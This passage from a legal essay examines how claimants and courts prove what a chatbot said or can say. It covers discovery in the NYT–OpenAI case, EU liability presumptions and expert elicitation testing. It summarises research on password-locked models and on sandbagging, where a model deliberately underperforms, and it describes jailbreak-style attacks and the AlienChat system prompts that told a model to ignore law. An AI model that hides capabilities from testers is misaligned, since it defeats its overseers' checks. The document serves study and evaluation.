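| 1 in 10 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 48% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

A company will often want to argue both that dangerous answers are extremely rare and that its failure to reproduce this one suggests a forgery. These arguments undercut each other, because if the answer is as rare as the company says, a judge should expect 100 attempts to reproduce it to fail even when the log is genuine.

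The table also assumes that the tester has recreated the right conditions. Even rewording a query can greatly change the odds of an output, so a test that leaves out the user's earlier messages or stored memories may not measure the odds in the user's actual conversation. A thousand failed attempts to reproduce the output under the wrong conditions would not help the company much.

Reproducing the answer shows that the chatbot can give it and makes forgery less likely. It does not prove that the claimant received the answer on the day he says he did, since he might have learned of it from someone else's test.

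Reproduction is harder once the company has retired the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a user who says that it harmed him in 2025 can no longer repeat the conversation in the app. But a company can withdraw a model and still keep its weights, and a court could order the company to run the model for an expert. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

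The weights alone may not be enough, because ChatGPT's output to users also depended on a system prompt, safety filters and a memory feature. A claimant who asks a company to preserve a model should ask for these too. Without them, an expert can test only the old model rather than the whole product, and either side could attribute an unfavorable result to the missing components.

### Exhibit J and the right to see failed attempts

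When the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached Exhibit J, a collection of outputs in which GPT-4 reproduced text from 100 Times articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts to force the model to repeat the articles, and that people do not use ChatGPT in this way. OpenAI also wanted to know how many of the newspaper's attempts had failed.

In its *Opposition to OpenAI's Motion* (2024), The New York Times agreed to hand over the prompts and settings behind the outputs in its complaint but refused to disclose its other prompting attempts. Employees and a non-testifying consultant had made those attempts for its lawyers, and the Times argued that they were work product, material prepared for a lawsuit that US law generally shields from the other side. It did not intend to rely on Exhibit J at trial if OpenAI met its disclosure obligations. Its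 experts would prepare new demonstrations, which OpenAI could examine.

A California court soon took a similar position in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Authors had asked ChatGPT to summarise their books and attached the accurate summaries to their complaint as evidence that OpenAI had trained on the books. As Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains, OpenAI asked for all the authors' prompts and outputs, including those that did not support the claim. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce them.

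In August 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned that order. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), she reasoned that the prompts revealed the authors' lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT, because the lawyers had written them. The authors had given up protection for the prompts they used in the complaint but, as McGuireWoods (2024) notes, not for those they had not disclosed.

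Her ruling makes sense where the claimant only wants to prove that something happened or can happen. If ChatGPT copied an article once, 10,000 failed attempts do not change that, but they matter a great deal if the claimant also argues that ChatGPT often copies articles. A judge who sees only the Times's 100 successes can't tell whether they took 200 attempts or 200,000, and should not treat them as evidence of how often ChatGPT copies.

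A claimant who wants to prove a rate can avoid this problem by having a testifying expert run a separate test and keep every result. US federal rules require most such experts to disclose the facts and data they considered. The claimant's lawyers can still explore the chatbot privately beforehand, but if the expert uses their findings to choose prompts, he may have to disclose those findings too.

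Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant under oath.

OpenAI could also check the exhibit against its own records. According to News Plaintiffs, soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched the logs of its API, the service through which software developers use its models, for the exhibit's examples. If a company can find a disputed output in its own logs, it has little need to reproduce it.

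### The orders to hand over millions of chats

The Times needed the logs because, as it told the court in its letter, it would prove infringement through OpenAI's documents and data and through experts, rather than through Exhibit J.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. As she recounts in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), the company argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it had destroyed could not materially help the publishers.

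That argument works only if users deleted chats at random. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a paywalled article may be more likely to delete the chat or use a temporary one. The remaining logs would then understate how often ChatGPT copies articles, however many billions OpenAI had kept. OpenAI later got its general duty to keep deleted chats lifted.

The parties also fought over how many logs the publishers could see. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers then asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details from this sample but then refused to hand over all of it, offering instead to search it and supply the results. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million (*Order*, 2025).

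OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to the claims. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to find particular copied articles, but measuring how often copying occurs also requires the chats without copying, because the rate is a share of all chats. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that chats without any of the publishers' text can also matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, which in US law permits some copying without permission.

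Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. He cited the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence. It warns that a party offering to run the searches itself can look like it is trying to control the evidence, since the other side can't check what the search counts as a match.

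The publishers received the logs in December with 19 billion redactions, more than 1,000 per conversation by Wang's calculation. She told OpenAI at a hearing that it had made the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes as recently discovered. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), ChatGPT generated them before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop it from regurgitating books and news articles. They may therefore be better evidence of what the model produced without the filter.

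But News Plaintiffs point out that the additional logs contain no chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles online while answering. Of the large sets of logs, only the sample of 20 million contains such chats. An expert can't simply combine the two collections and report a single rate of copying, because users were using different versions of the product.

### The sanctions motion and inferences from lost evidence

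On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that the company destroyed nearly all of its API logs, as well as billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or chosen not to save. They say it also compressed tens of billions of other logs, on at least 24 occasions, so that nobody could search them. They allege that some of the deletions came after Wang's order of May 2025.

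The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. In May 2025 its employee Vincent Monaco declared that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content and would have to build one. MLex's *OpenAI witness wasn't prepared, will sit for extra deposition, US judge rules* (2026) reports that Wang later ordered him to testify again because he had not been sufficiently prepared the first time. The publishers say he then admitted that OpenAI already had search tools and more than 80 million chats stripped of identifying details.

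The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs, while letting the publishers use it for limited purposes. They also want a finding that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work and use of it to support ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would not be allowed to dispute this finding, and the judge would tell the jury to accept it. The publishers would have a general finding about ChatGPT in place of the individual outputs they say they can no longer find.

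Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. It applies only if a party had a duty to keep the evidence but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace what was lost. If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order only what is necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the publishers tell the jury about the deletions.

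A court may draw an adverse inference, presuming that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Even gross carelessness is not enough. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit held that the ordinary civil standard of proof applies to this intent.

OpenAI can contest each step by arguing that it had no duty to keep a particular chat, that the remaining logs are an adequate replacement, or that it deleted chats because users asked it to. The publishers reply that a company must intend to keep evidence from its opponents if it deletes logs while wrongly telling a court that it cannot search them.

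Rule 37(b) gives the publishers an alternative. It allows a judge to punish disobedience of a court order, including by treating disputed facts as proved, and it does not require intent to deprive. Wang's order of May 2025 is therefore very useful to them, but it cannot help with logs that OpenAI deleted before that date. For those logs, the official commentary on Rule 37(e) warns judges not to use the provision for repairing harm to impose the equivalent of an adverse inference.

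Even if OpenAI broke the order, the finding may go further than the losses justify. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample of 20 million, because of deletions and a processing error. If the missing chats were five times as likely as the others to contain copied articles, the true rate in the original sample would be 1.4 times the measured rate. That is a substantial error, but correcting it would not show that rare copying was systematic. The billions of chats that OpenAI deleted before anyone drew a sample could have caused a larger error.

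According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million logs. It could no longer use that figure if the publishers got their way. Barring the figure would be a narrower remedy than declaring the opposite to be true, and the publishers would still have to prove how much ChatGPT copied. Even a finding that the opposite was true would not identify which articles ChatGPT copied, so the publishers would need other evidence to claim damages for particular works.

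OpenAI filed its response in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices in a hard-fought case. OpenAI had earlier argued that its collection of 78 million chats, most of the 88 million, was not a new source because it came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million sample.

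In late November 2026, OpenAI's list of rulings in the case included none on the motion. Both sides had meanwhile asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial.

### When an accident is itself evidence of negligence

Even a claimant with a perfect log may be unable to show what the company did wrong. He can prove that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but not that somebody skipped a test or ignored a warning. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", sometimes allows a jury to infer negligence from the accident. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's warehouse onto a man in the street. An English court held that he did not have to prove how it happened, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless.

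In its traditional US form, res ipsa loquitur applies if the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the claimant did not cause it himself. In most states the jury may then infer negligence but does not have to. The defendant can respond with evidence that it took proper care or that something else caused the accident.

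Someone suing over a chatbot must show that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, which is very hard because language models sometimes give bad answers even when the developer has been careful. Judge Cason made much the same point when she refused to treat ChatGPT's false statement about Mark Walters as proof of negligence. The requirement would be easier to meet for a failure that ordinary precautions reliably prevent, such as a chatbot showing one customer's bank statement to another.

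The company can also dispute that it had control, because the user writes the prompt and another business may have built the app. Its argument will be strong if the user spent an hour trying to get round its safeguards, but weak if he asked a simple question about a painkiller.

American product liability law has a similar rule that does not require negligence. Under the Restatement, a jury can infer that a product was defective if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. A driver whose new car suddenly loses its brakes may not have to identify the faulty part. Both rules apply only after the claimant has proved the accident, so neither would help the man with the painkiller if the company denied that its chatbot gave him the dose.

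### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, gives claimants more help. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The man with the painkiller could present his medical records, proof that he had used the chatbot that day, and the message to his friend. The company might then have to disclose the log, its test results and reports of similar answers.

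The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also order the claimant to disclose evidence that the company needs for its defence. According to the directive's preamble, a company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A European court could therefore be less receptive to a company's argument that it has no ready-made tool for searching its logs.

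Article 10 sets out when the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both:

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How the company can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect | Show that it does not have the evidence, or prove that the product was not defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Show that it complied, or that the rule concerns a different danger |
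| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | A defect | Show that the product worked properly, or that nobody could have foreseen the use |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | A causal link | Prove another cause, such as an existing liver disease |
| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Show that the claimant could reasonably have proved the point, or disprove it |

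The company can rebut all of these presumptions. Its failure to disclose a log counts against it only if it had the log to disclose, so if it deleted the log in the ordinary course before any dispute, the claimant may gain nothing from the log's absence. He would have a better argument if the law required the company to keep such records. The preamble gives the example of a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule because it lacks a legally required means of recording its operation. The EU's AI Act provides for automatic logging in systems it classes as high-risk, but a general chatbot will often fall outside that class.

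The presumption for cases of excessive difficulty seems designed with AI in mind. According to the preamble, a claimant can show such difficulty without explaining how an AI system works or why its workings make causation harder to prove. He must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. If a court takes it to mean more likely than not, the presumption will add little in countries that already use that standard for civil claims. It could help claimants much more in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact.

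None of the presumptions directly establishes that the chatbot gave the claimant a particular answer. The presumption of a causal link might do so indirectly. If the claimant proves that the chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses and that he suffered the kind of liver damage they cause, a court could presume that the defect caused his injury, which implies that he received such an answer. The court could also require him to prove that he received the answer before it presumes causation. Under the first approach, the company would have a good reason to keep its logs, because a record of a safe answer would be its best defence.

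The directive also does not settle whether it covers bad advice. It counts software as a product, but its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot company will compare its chatbot's answer to that column, while the claimant will say that the software that generated the answer was defective. The claimant seems to have the better argument, since the chatbot creates the advice and a newspaper only carries it.

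The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. If a company released a chatbot in November 2026 and it injures someone in January 2027, the 1985 directive will normally still apply. A later update may bring the product under the new rules if it is a substantial modification, so the date of each version also matters. If a member state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the new directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

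The directive leaves many other claims to national law, including those for purely financial loss and discrimination. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused their damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

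## Showing what the system can do

A claimant who has lost his chat log can still have an expert test the chatbot, and one who challenges its design will need tests even if he still has the log. The expert has to make the chatbot produce the harmful output. The two sides will then argue about the expert's method, because a skilled tester with enough time can get answers that few users would ever see.

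### Five levels of effort

An expert who gets nothing by simply asking can try harder, and the method he ends up using affects what a success proves.

| Method | What the tester does | What a success proves |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | Asks what an ordinary user would ask | An ordinary user could get this answer |
| Repeated sampling | Asks the same thing many times | An ordinary user could get it, though perhaps very rarely |
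| Better prompts | Rewords the request, adds examples or a role, builds up over a long conversation, or has software search for wording that works | A user who found such a prompt could get it |
| Tools and scaffolding | Connects the model to a search engine, a code runner, or software that divides up and checks its work | The model and the added software can do it together |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen examples | Someone able to retrain the model could get it |

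If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in reply to a plain question, the company can't blame the tester's technique. Asking the same question many times takes longer but requires no more skill, and millions of people asking about painkillers do much the same thing. Angell and colleagues found that this repeated sampling can be enough to get harmful answers from a model that rarely gives them.

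When a tester uses better prompts, the company can object that the prompts supplied the answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not effectively supply the capability itself. A tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. Similarly, an expert could fairly ask the chatbot to answer as a hurried doctor would, but a prompt that states the dangerous dose and asks the chatbot to repeat it would show only that the chatbot can copy.

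Tools and scaffolding raise a similar problem, because a system's success may depend more on the added software than on the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, planted nine security weaknesses in a program and had a very small language model look for them. With hand-written detection rules, a prepared collection of attacks and a tool that checks for crashes, the model found all nine. Without those parts, it confirmed none by crashing the program, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. The paper also cites research in which one model completed between 20% and 80% of the same computer tasks, depending on the software around it. An expert who tests an AI agent should therefore use the tools that came with the product, or explain why he used others.

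Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a retraining service that the company offers. Anyone can fine-tune a model that its developer has released for download, so the public could repeat an expert's result. Users cannot fine-tune a chatbot that they can reach only through an app. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. If an expert trained the chatbot on thousands of dangerous doses, it would soon recommend them, but that would prove nothing about the chatbot the claimant used.

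### Why a failure proves less than a success

One genuinely dangerous answer proves that the tested version of a system can give it under the test conditions, even if every other answer is harmless. A failure to get such an answer shows only that this tester did not get one with these methods and this many tries. Test results therefore set a lower bound on what the system can do. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found yet might bring it out.

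A failure is still evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the test was to catch the capability. Suppose a judge starts out thinking it equally likely that the chatbot can or can't recommend a dangerous dose. If the test would catch the capability 90% of the time, a failure should lower his estimate that the chatbot has it from 50% to about 9%. If the test would catch it only 10% of the time, his estimate should fall only to about 47%, so the expert's test barely helps the company.

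A success counts only if the output is what the tester says it is. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 automatically generated attacks each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced by newer models, and used other models to grade the replies. This automatic grading counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, often because a refusal followed the format the attacker asked for. A team member read those replies and found no usable harmful instructions. For GPT-4o, the automatic grading counted 60.9% of attacks as successful, and the team member confirmed harm in 45.8%.

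The human reading also has weaknesses. One person did it, once, and kept no record of the individual decisions, which an opposing lawyer would ask to see. Automatic graders using a published and somewhat looser standard put Claude's rate between about 2% and 12%. In the painkiller case, a pharmacist should check every dose the expert calls dangerous, because whether a dose is dangerous may depend on the weight or illnesses the user mentioned.

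### Experiments with hidden skills

Researchers can find out how often a test would catch a capability by hiding one in a model and then looking for it, as a laboratory checks a blood test on samples known to be positive. Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 with what they call password-locked models. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

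Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers had good examples to train on. A single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill on tasks that called for a long answer. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

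Without good examples, the results were less reliable. When the team trained the locked model on examples written by a weaker model, its performance stayed well below what the password would have unlocked, no matter how many examples they used. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This usually worked if the locked model already got some answers right. It worked less well on mathematics, because the model had learned to imitate a very poor solver and so produced few correct answers to reward.

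In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit breaking to make the skills harder to find. This method changes both a model's internal processing and its answers when the password is absent. Good prompts could still recover the hidden skill from these models on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it for writing code. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both kinds of test model and notes that a tester can partly recover a hidden skill without training by writing the first words of the model's answer.

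These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The models were small, and the researchers knew the models had the skill. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into a toy model from the start of training instead of adding it afterwards, unlocking took two to four times as much data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform deliberately because of goals they have developed.

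A court should treat a failure to elicit a capability by prompting alone as weak evidence that the model lacks it. The company can usually fine-tune its own model, while the claimant's expert often has only the public app. If the company says that its chatbot can't recommend dangerous doses, the claimant can fairly ask whether it tried fine-tuning and what happened. A failure by the claimant's expert is much weaker evidence than a failure by a company that tried fine-tuning, because the expert could not use that method, which is the most effective one.

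### Studies of outdated models

An expert may rely on published research instead of running tests, but much of that research uses models that were already out of date when they were tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. For 12,668 of them, it compared the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests, using an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

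Most papers do not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of them. Among 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was much smaller, at 3.52 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain even though its direction seems secure.

Weak testing makes the problem worse. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Only 21.2% of the papers on such models whose full text was available said whether the mode was on. Small handicaps also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine separate choices, such as leaving out tools or using a cheaper version, each lowered a model's performance by 10%, the model would show only 39% of what it can do. They warn that real handicaps are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative.

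They also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general even though the researchers tested only particular models. A company could quote such an abstract to argue that AI can't do what the claimant alleges. The claimant's lawyer should then ask which model the researchers used, and with what settings.

An old study can still be good evidence, though. If GPT-4o mini injured someone in 2024, a study of GPT-4o mini from that year may be more useful than anything about a current model.

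### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

A test that produces no harmful answers can still show that some are likely after release. For each test question, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model will give a harmful answer, even if it never does so during the test. If they are looking for one particular sentence, they can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without generating any answers.

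Their forecast uses the ten questions with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score:

−log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many kinds of data, the highest score among n questions rises almost linearly with the logarithm of n. The researchers fit a line to their ten scores and extend it to the number of questions they expect after release.

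Suppose an expert has 1,000 questions about painkillers. The most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing the harmful dose, and the tenth most dangerous has a chance of 1 in 1,000,000. The worst of 1,000 questions is thus at 1 in 10,000. Ten questions in 1,000 is one in every 100, so the worst of 100 questions would typically be at about 1 in 1,000,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

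| Number of questions | Chance of the harmful dose for the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

An expert who asked each of his 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that 100,000 questions from the public would include one that the system would answer with the harmful dose about once in every 60 tries.

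Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using generated questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecast for the most dangerous question was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. A company could therefore argue that the method tends to overestimate the risk.

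The forecast also assumes that the public will ask the same sorts of questions as the tester, and it relies on only ten data points. The researchers did not check it beyond about 1,000 times the size of the original test, while a popular chatbot may answer a million times as many questions as its developer tried. An opposing expert could reasonably ask for the calculation to be repeated on several different sets of questions to see whether the result holds.

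### How much effort is fair

The claimant can argue that the public will test a chatbot more thoroughly than any expert. Millions of users will send it long, confused, misspelt and desperate messages, some of which will resemble the odd prompts that the company calls artificial. An expert who searches cleverly for a week may find only what users would have stumbled on within a month. The company also knows that some people will try to get round its safeguards, and under product liability law a maker should generally consider foreseeable misuse.

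The company can answer that a clever search finds outputs no user would ever meet. Jones and colleagues themselves warn that tests which optimise for a behaviour can turn up instances too rare to come up in practice. OpenAI said something similar about the prompts behind the Times's Exhibit J. The company can also argue that any general-purpose model will produce something harmful if an expert works on it long enough, so one such output can't prove a defect by itself.

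Both arguments are sound, and which one should prevail depends on how the harm happened. An expert who needed 500 prompts and a fictional doctor to get a dangerous dose does little to help the man who asked a plain question about a painkiller. But if a criminal used a disguised request to get a chatbot's help with a cyberattack, the victim's expert may fairly use disguised requests too, because the disguise was part of how the attack happened. Fine-tuning will rarely be a fair test of an ordinary user's claim, but a company has good reason to try it when deciding whether its model has reached a threshold for extra precautions.

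Comparing the product with its competitors can show whether the tester or the product caused a harmful answer. The expert sends the same prompts, the same number of times, to several competing chatbots. If they all give the dangerous dose, the prompts may be to blame, or the whole industry may have the same fault. If only the defendant's chatbot gives it, the company will find it hard to blame the prompts. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, the same kinds of attack drew usable harmful content from one model almost half the time and never from the other. A result like that also helps a claimant who must identify a safer alternative design.

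Even a fair test may come too late to show fault. US courts generally judge a product's design and warnings by the risks that were foreseeable when the company sold it. The European Union's new directive gives companies a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove it. That time includes any period in which the company still controls the product, so a company that continues to update its chatbot may have to keep up with the research.

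Suppose an expert in 2026 uses a newly invented technique to get a dangerous dose from a 2024 model. If the weights have not changed, he has proved that the model had this capability in 2024, but not that the developer could have found it then. The developer has no such excuse if the expert used plain questions or repeated sampling, which any company could have used from the start. Jones and colleagues published their forecasting method in February 2025. A company that released a chatbot after that date, having asked it 1,000 questions once each and seen nothing wrong, may have to explain why it did not look at the probabilities.

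### AlienChat and the difference between a model and a product

The company that sells a chatbot often did not make the model inside it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The system prompt is part of the system. A successful test of the finished product does not show which part was responsible for the result.

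A criminal case in Shanghai depended on this question. Two developers launched AlienChat, an AI companion app, in 2023 and ran it on language models from abroad. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the app had 116,000 registered users by the time police arrested the developers in April 2024. A random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users contained 3,618 obscene ones, or 29%. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one obscene chat.

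The AlienChat chats came from ordinary use, so nobody needed to elicit anything. They proved many instances of explicit text and, for paying users, a very strong propensity to produce it. They did not show why the app wrote so much of it. The trial court blamed the system prompts, in which the developers had written that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that the model could ignore morality, ethics and law. In September 2025 the court convicted the two developers of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

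The developers appealed, saying they had changed the prompts to make conversations livelier and more emotional. There was also testimony that users had steered the chats towards sex. A defence lawyer asked for experiments to test whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornography.

That experiment would have tested the wrong thing. Few prompts produce a particular answer every time, but a system prompt can still make explicit text far more common. A better experiment would send the same user messages to the same model under two system prompts, the developers' and a neutral one. If 29% of the chats became explicit with the developers' prompt and 1% with the neutral one, the prompt would account for nearly all of the problem. If the figures were 29% and 27%, the cause would lie mostly in the model or the users' messages. The expert could then separate those two causes by replacing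 the suggestive messages with innocent ones.

On December 3, 2026, the appeal court left the sentences unchanged but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. 刘 (2026) explains in the *Beijing News* report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that police, prosecutors and judges had disagreed about the charge from the beginning. Prosecutors had charged only dissemination. The wording matters because "producing" implies that the developers were the source of the text, while "disseminating" could also describe people who only passed on what the model and its users had written.

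Sun and colleagues, writing before the appeal judgment, read the conviction as placing the fault with the system's developers and not with the underlying model. The model still had the capability, since a system prompt can't make a model write explicit text that it is unable to write. According to the trial court, the foreign model could already write such text, and the developers' instructions made it do so regularly.

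Another Chinese court, in Yuyao, rejected the argument that users are to blame. *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [*Legal Daily*], 2026) describes the conviction of six people who had built a service for sexual chats and images. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output and had directly caused it. The judge added that a general-purpose model with built-in safety filters is not itself a criminal tool.

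Both groups of developers had deliberately weakened a model's restrictions, which makes these cases easier than most civil claims will be. Suppose instead that a pharmacy builds the painkiller chatbot on another company's model and tells it, in the system prompt, always to give a specific dose and never to send customers to a doctor. The man with liver damage could sue either business, and the experiment with two system prompts would help him choose. If the model gives safe answers under a neutral prompt, its developer has a good defence. If it gives dangerous answers under both prompts, the pharmacy can blame the model, but it will still have to explain why it did not test the chatbot with questions about painkillers before offering it to customers.

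## Measuring how often it happens in ordinary use

Suppose an expert has got the pharmacy's chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. A court deciding whether the design was defective, or whether customers needed a warning, may also want to know whether one customer in a hundred gets such an answer or one in ten million. The expert can answer only with a rate, and to interpret it the court needs to know what he counted, what he divided it by, which product and users he studied, and how much the result could be due to chance.

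### What a rate has to specify

The expert has to define the event he is counting. "A dangerous dose" might mean any amount above the limit on the packet, or only an amount likely to injure a healthy adult. He must also decide whether an answer counts if the chatbot adds a warning, and whether ten bad answers in one conversation are ten events or one. He should make these decisions before he sees the data, since each one changes the result.

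The choice of denominator can change the rate even more. In the painkiller example, 100 people a month get a dangerous dose, a rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations about painkillers. If the chatbot holds 10 billion conversations a month on all subjects, the same 100 cases come to 1 in 100 million. Both rates are correct, but the first is the risk to someone who asks about a painkiller, even though the company will prefer the second.

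Whichever denominator he chooses, the rate holds only for the versions, safeguards and users that he sampled.

Chance matters too, because a second sample of the same size would contain a different number of cases. Experts express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a rare event there is a rough shortcut, which is to take the number of cases and add and subtract twice its square root. With 24 cases, this gives a range of about 14 to 34. More exact calculations give the following:

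| Cases found | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3 (upper limit only) |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 24 | 15 to 36 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The relative width of the interval depends on the number of cases and hardly at all on the size of the sample. If an expert finds five cases in a billion conversations, the rate looks precise, but the true rate could be less than a third of that or more than twice as high.

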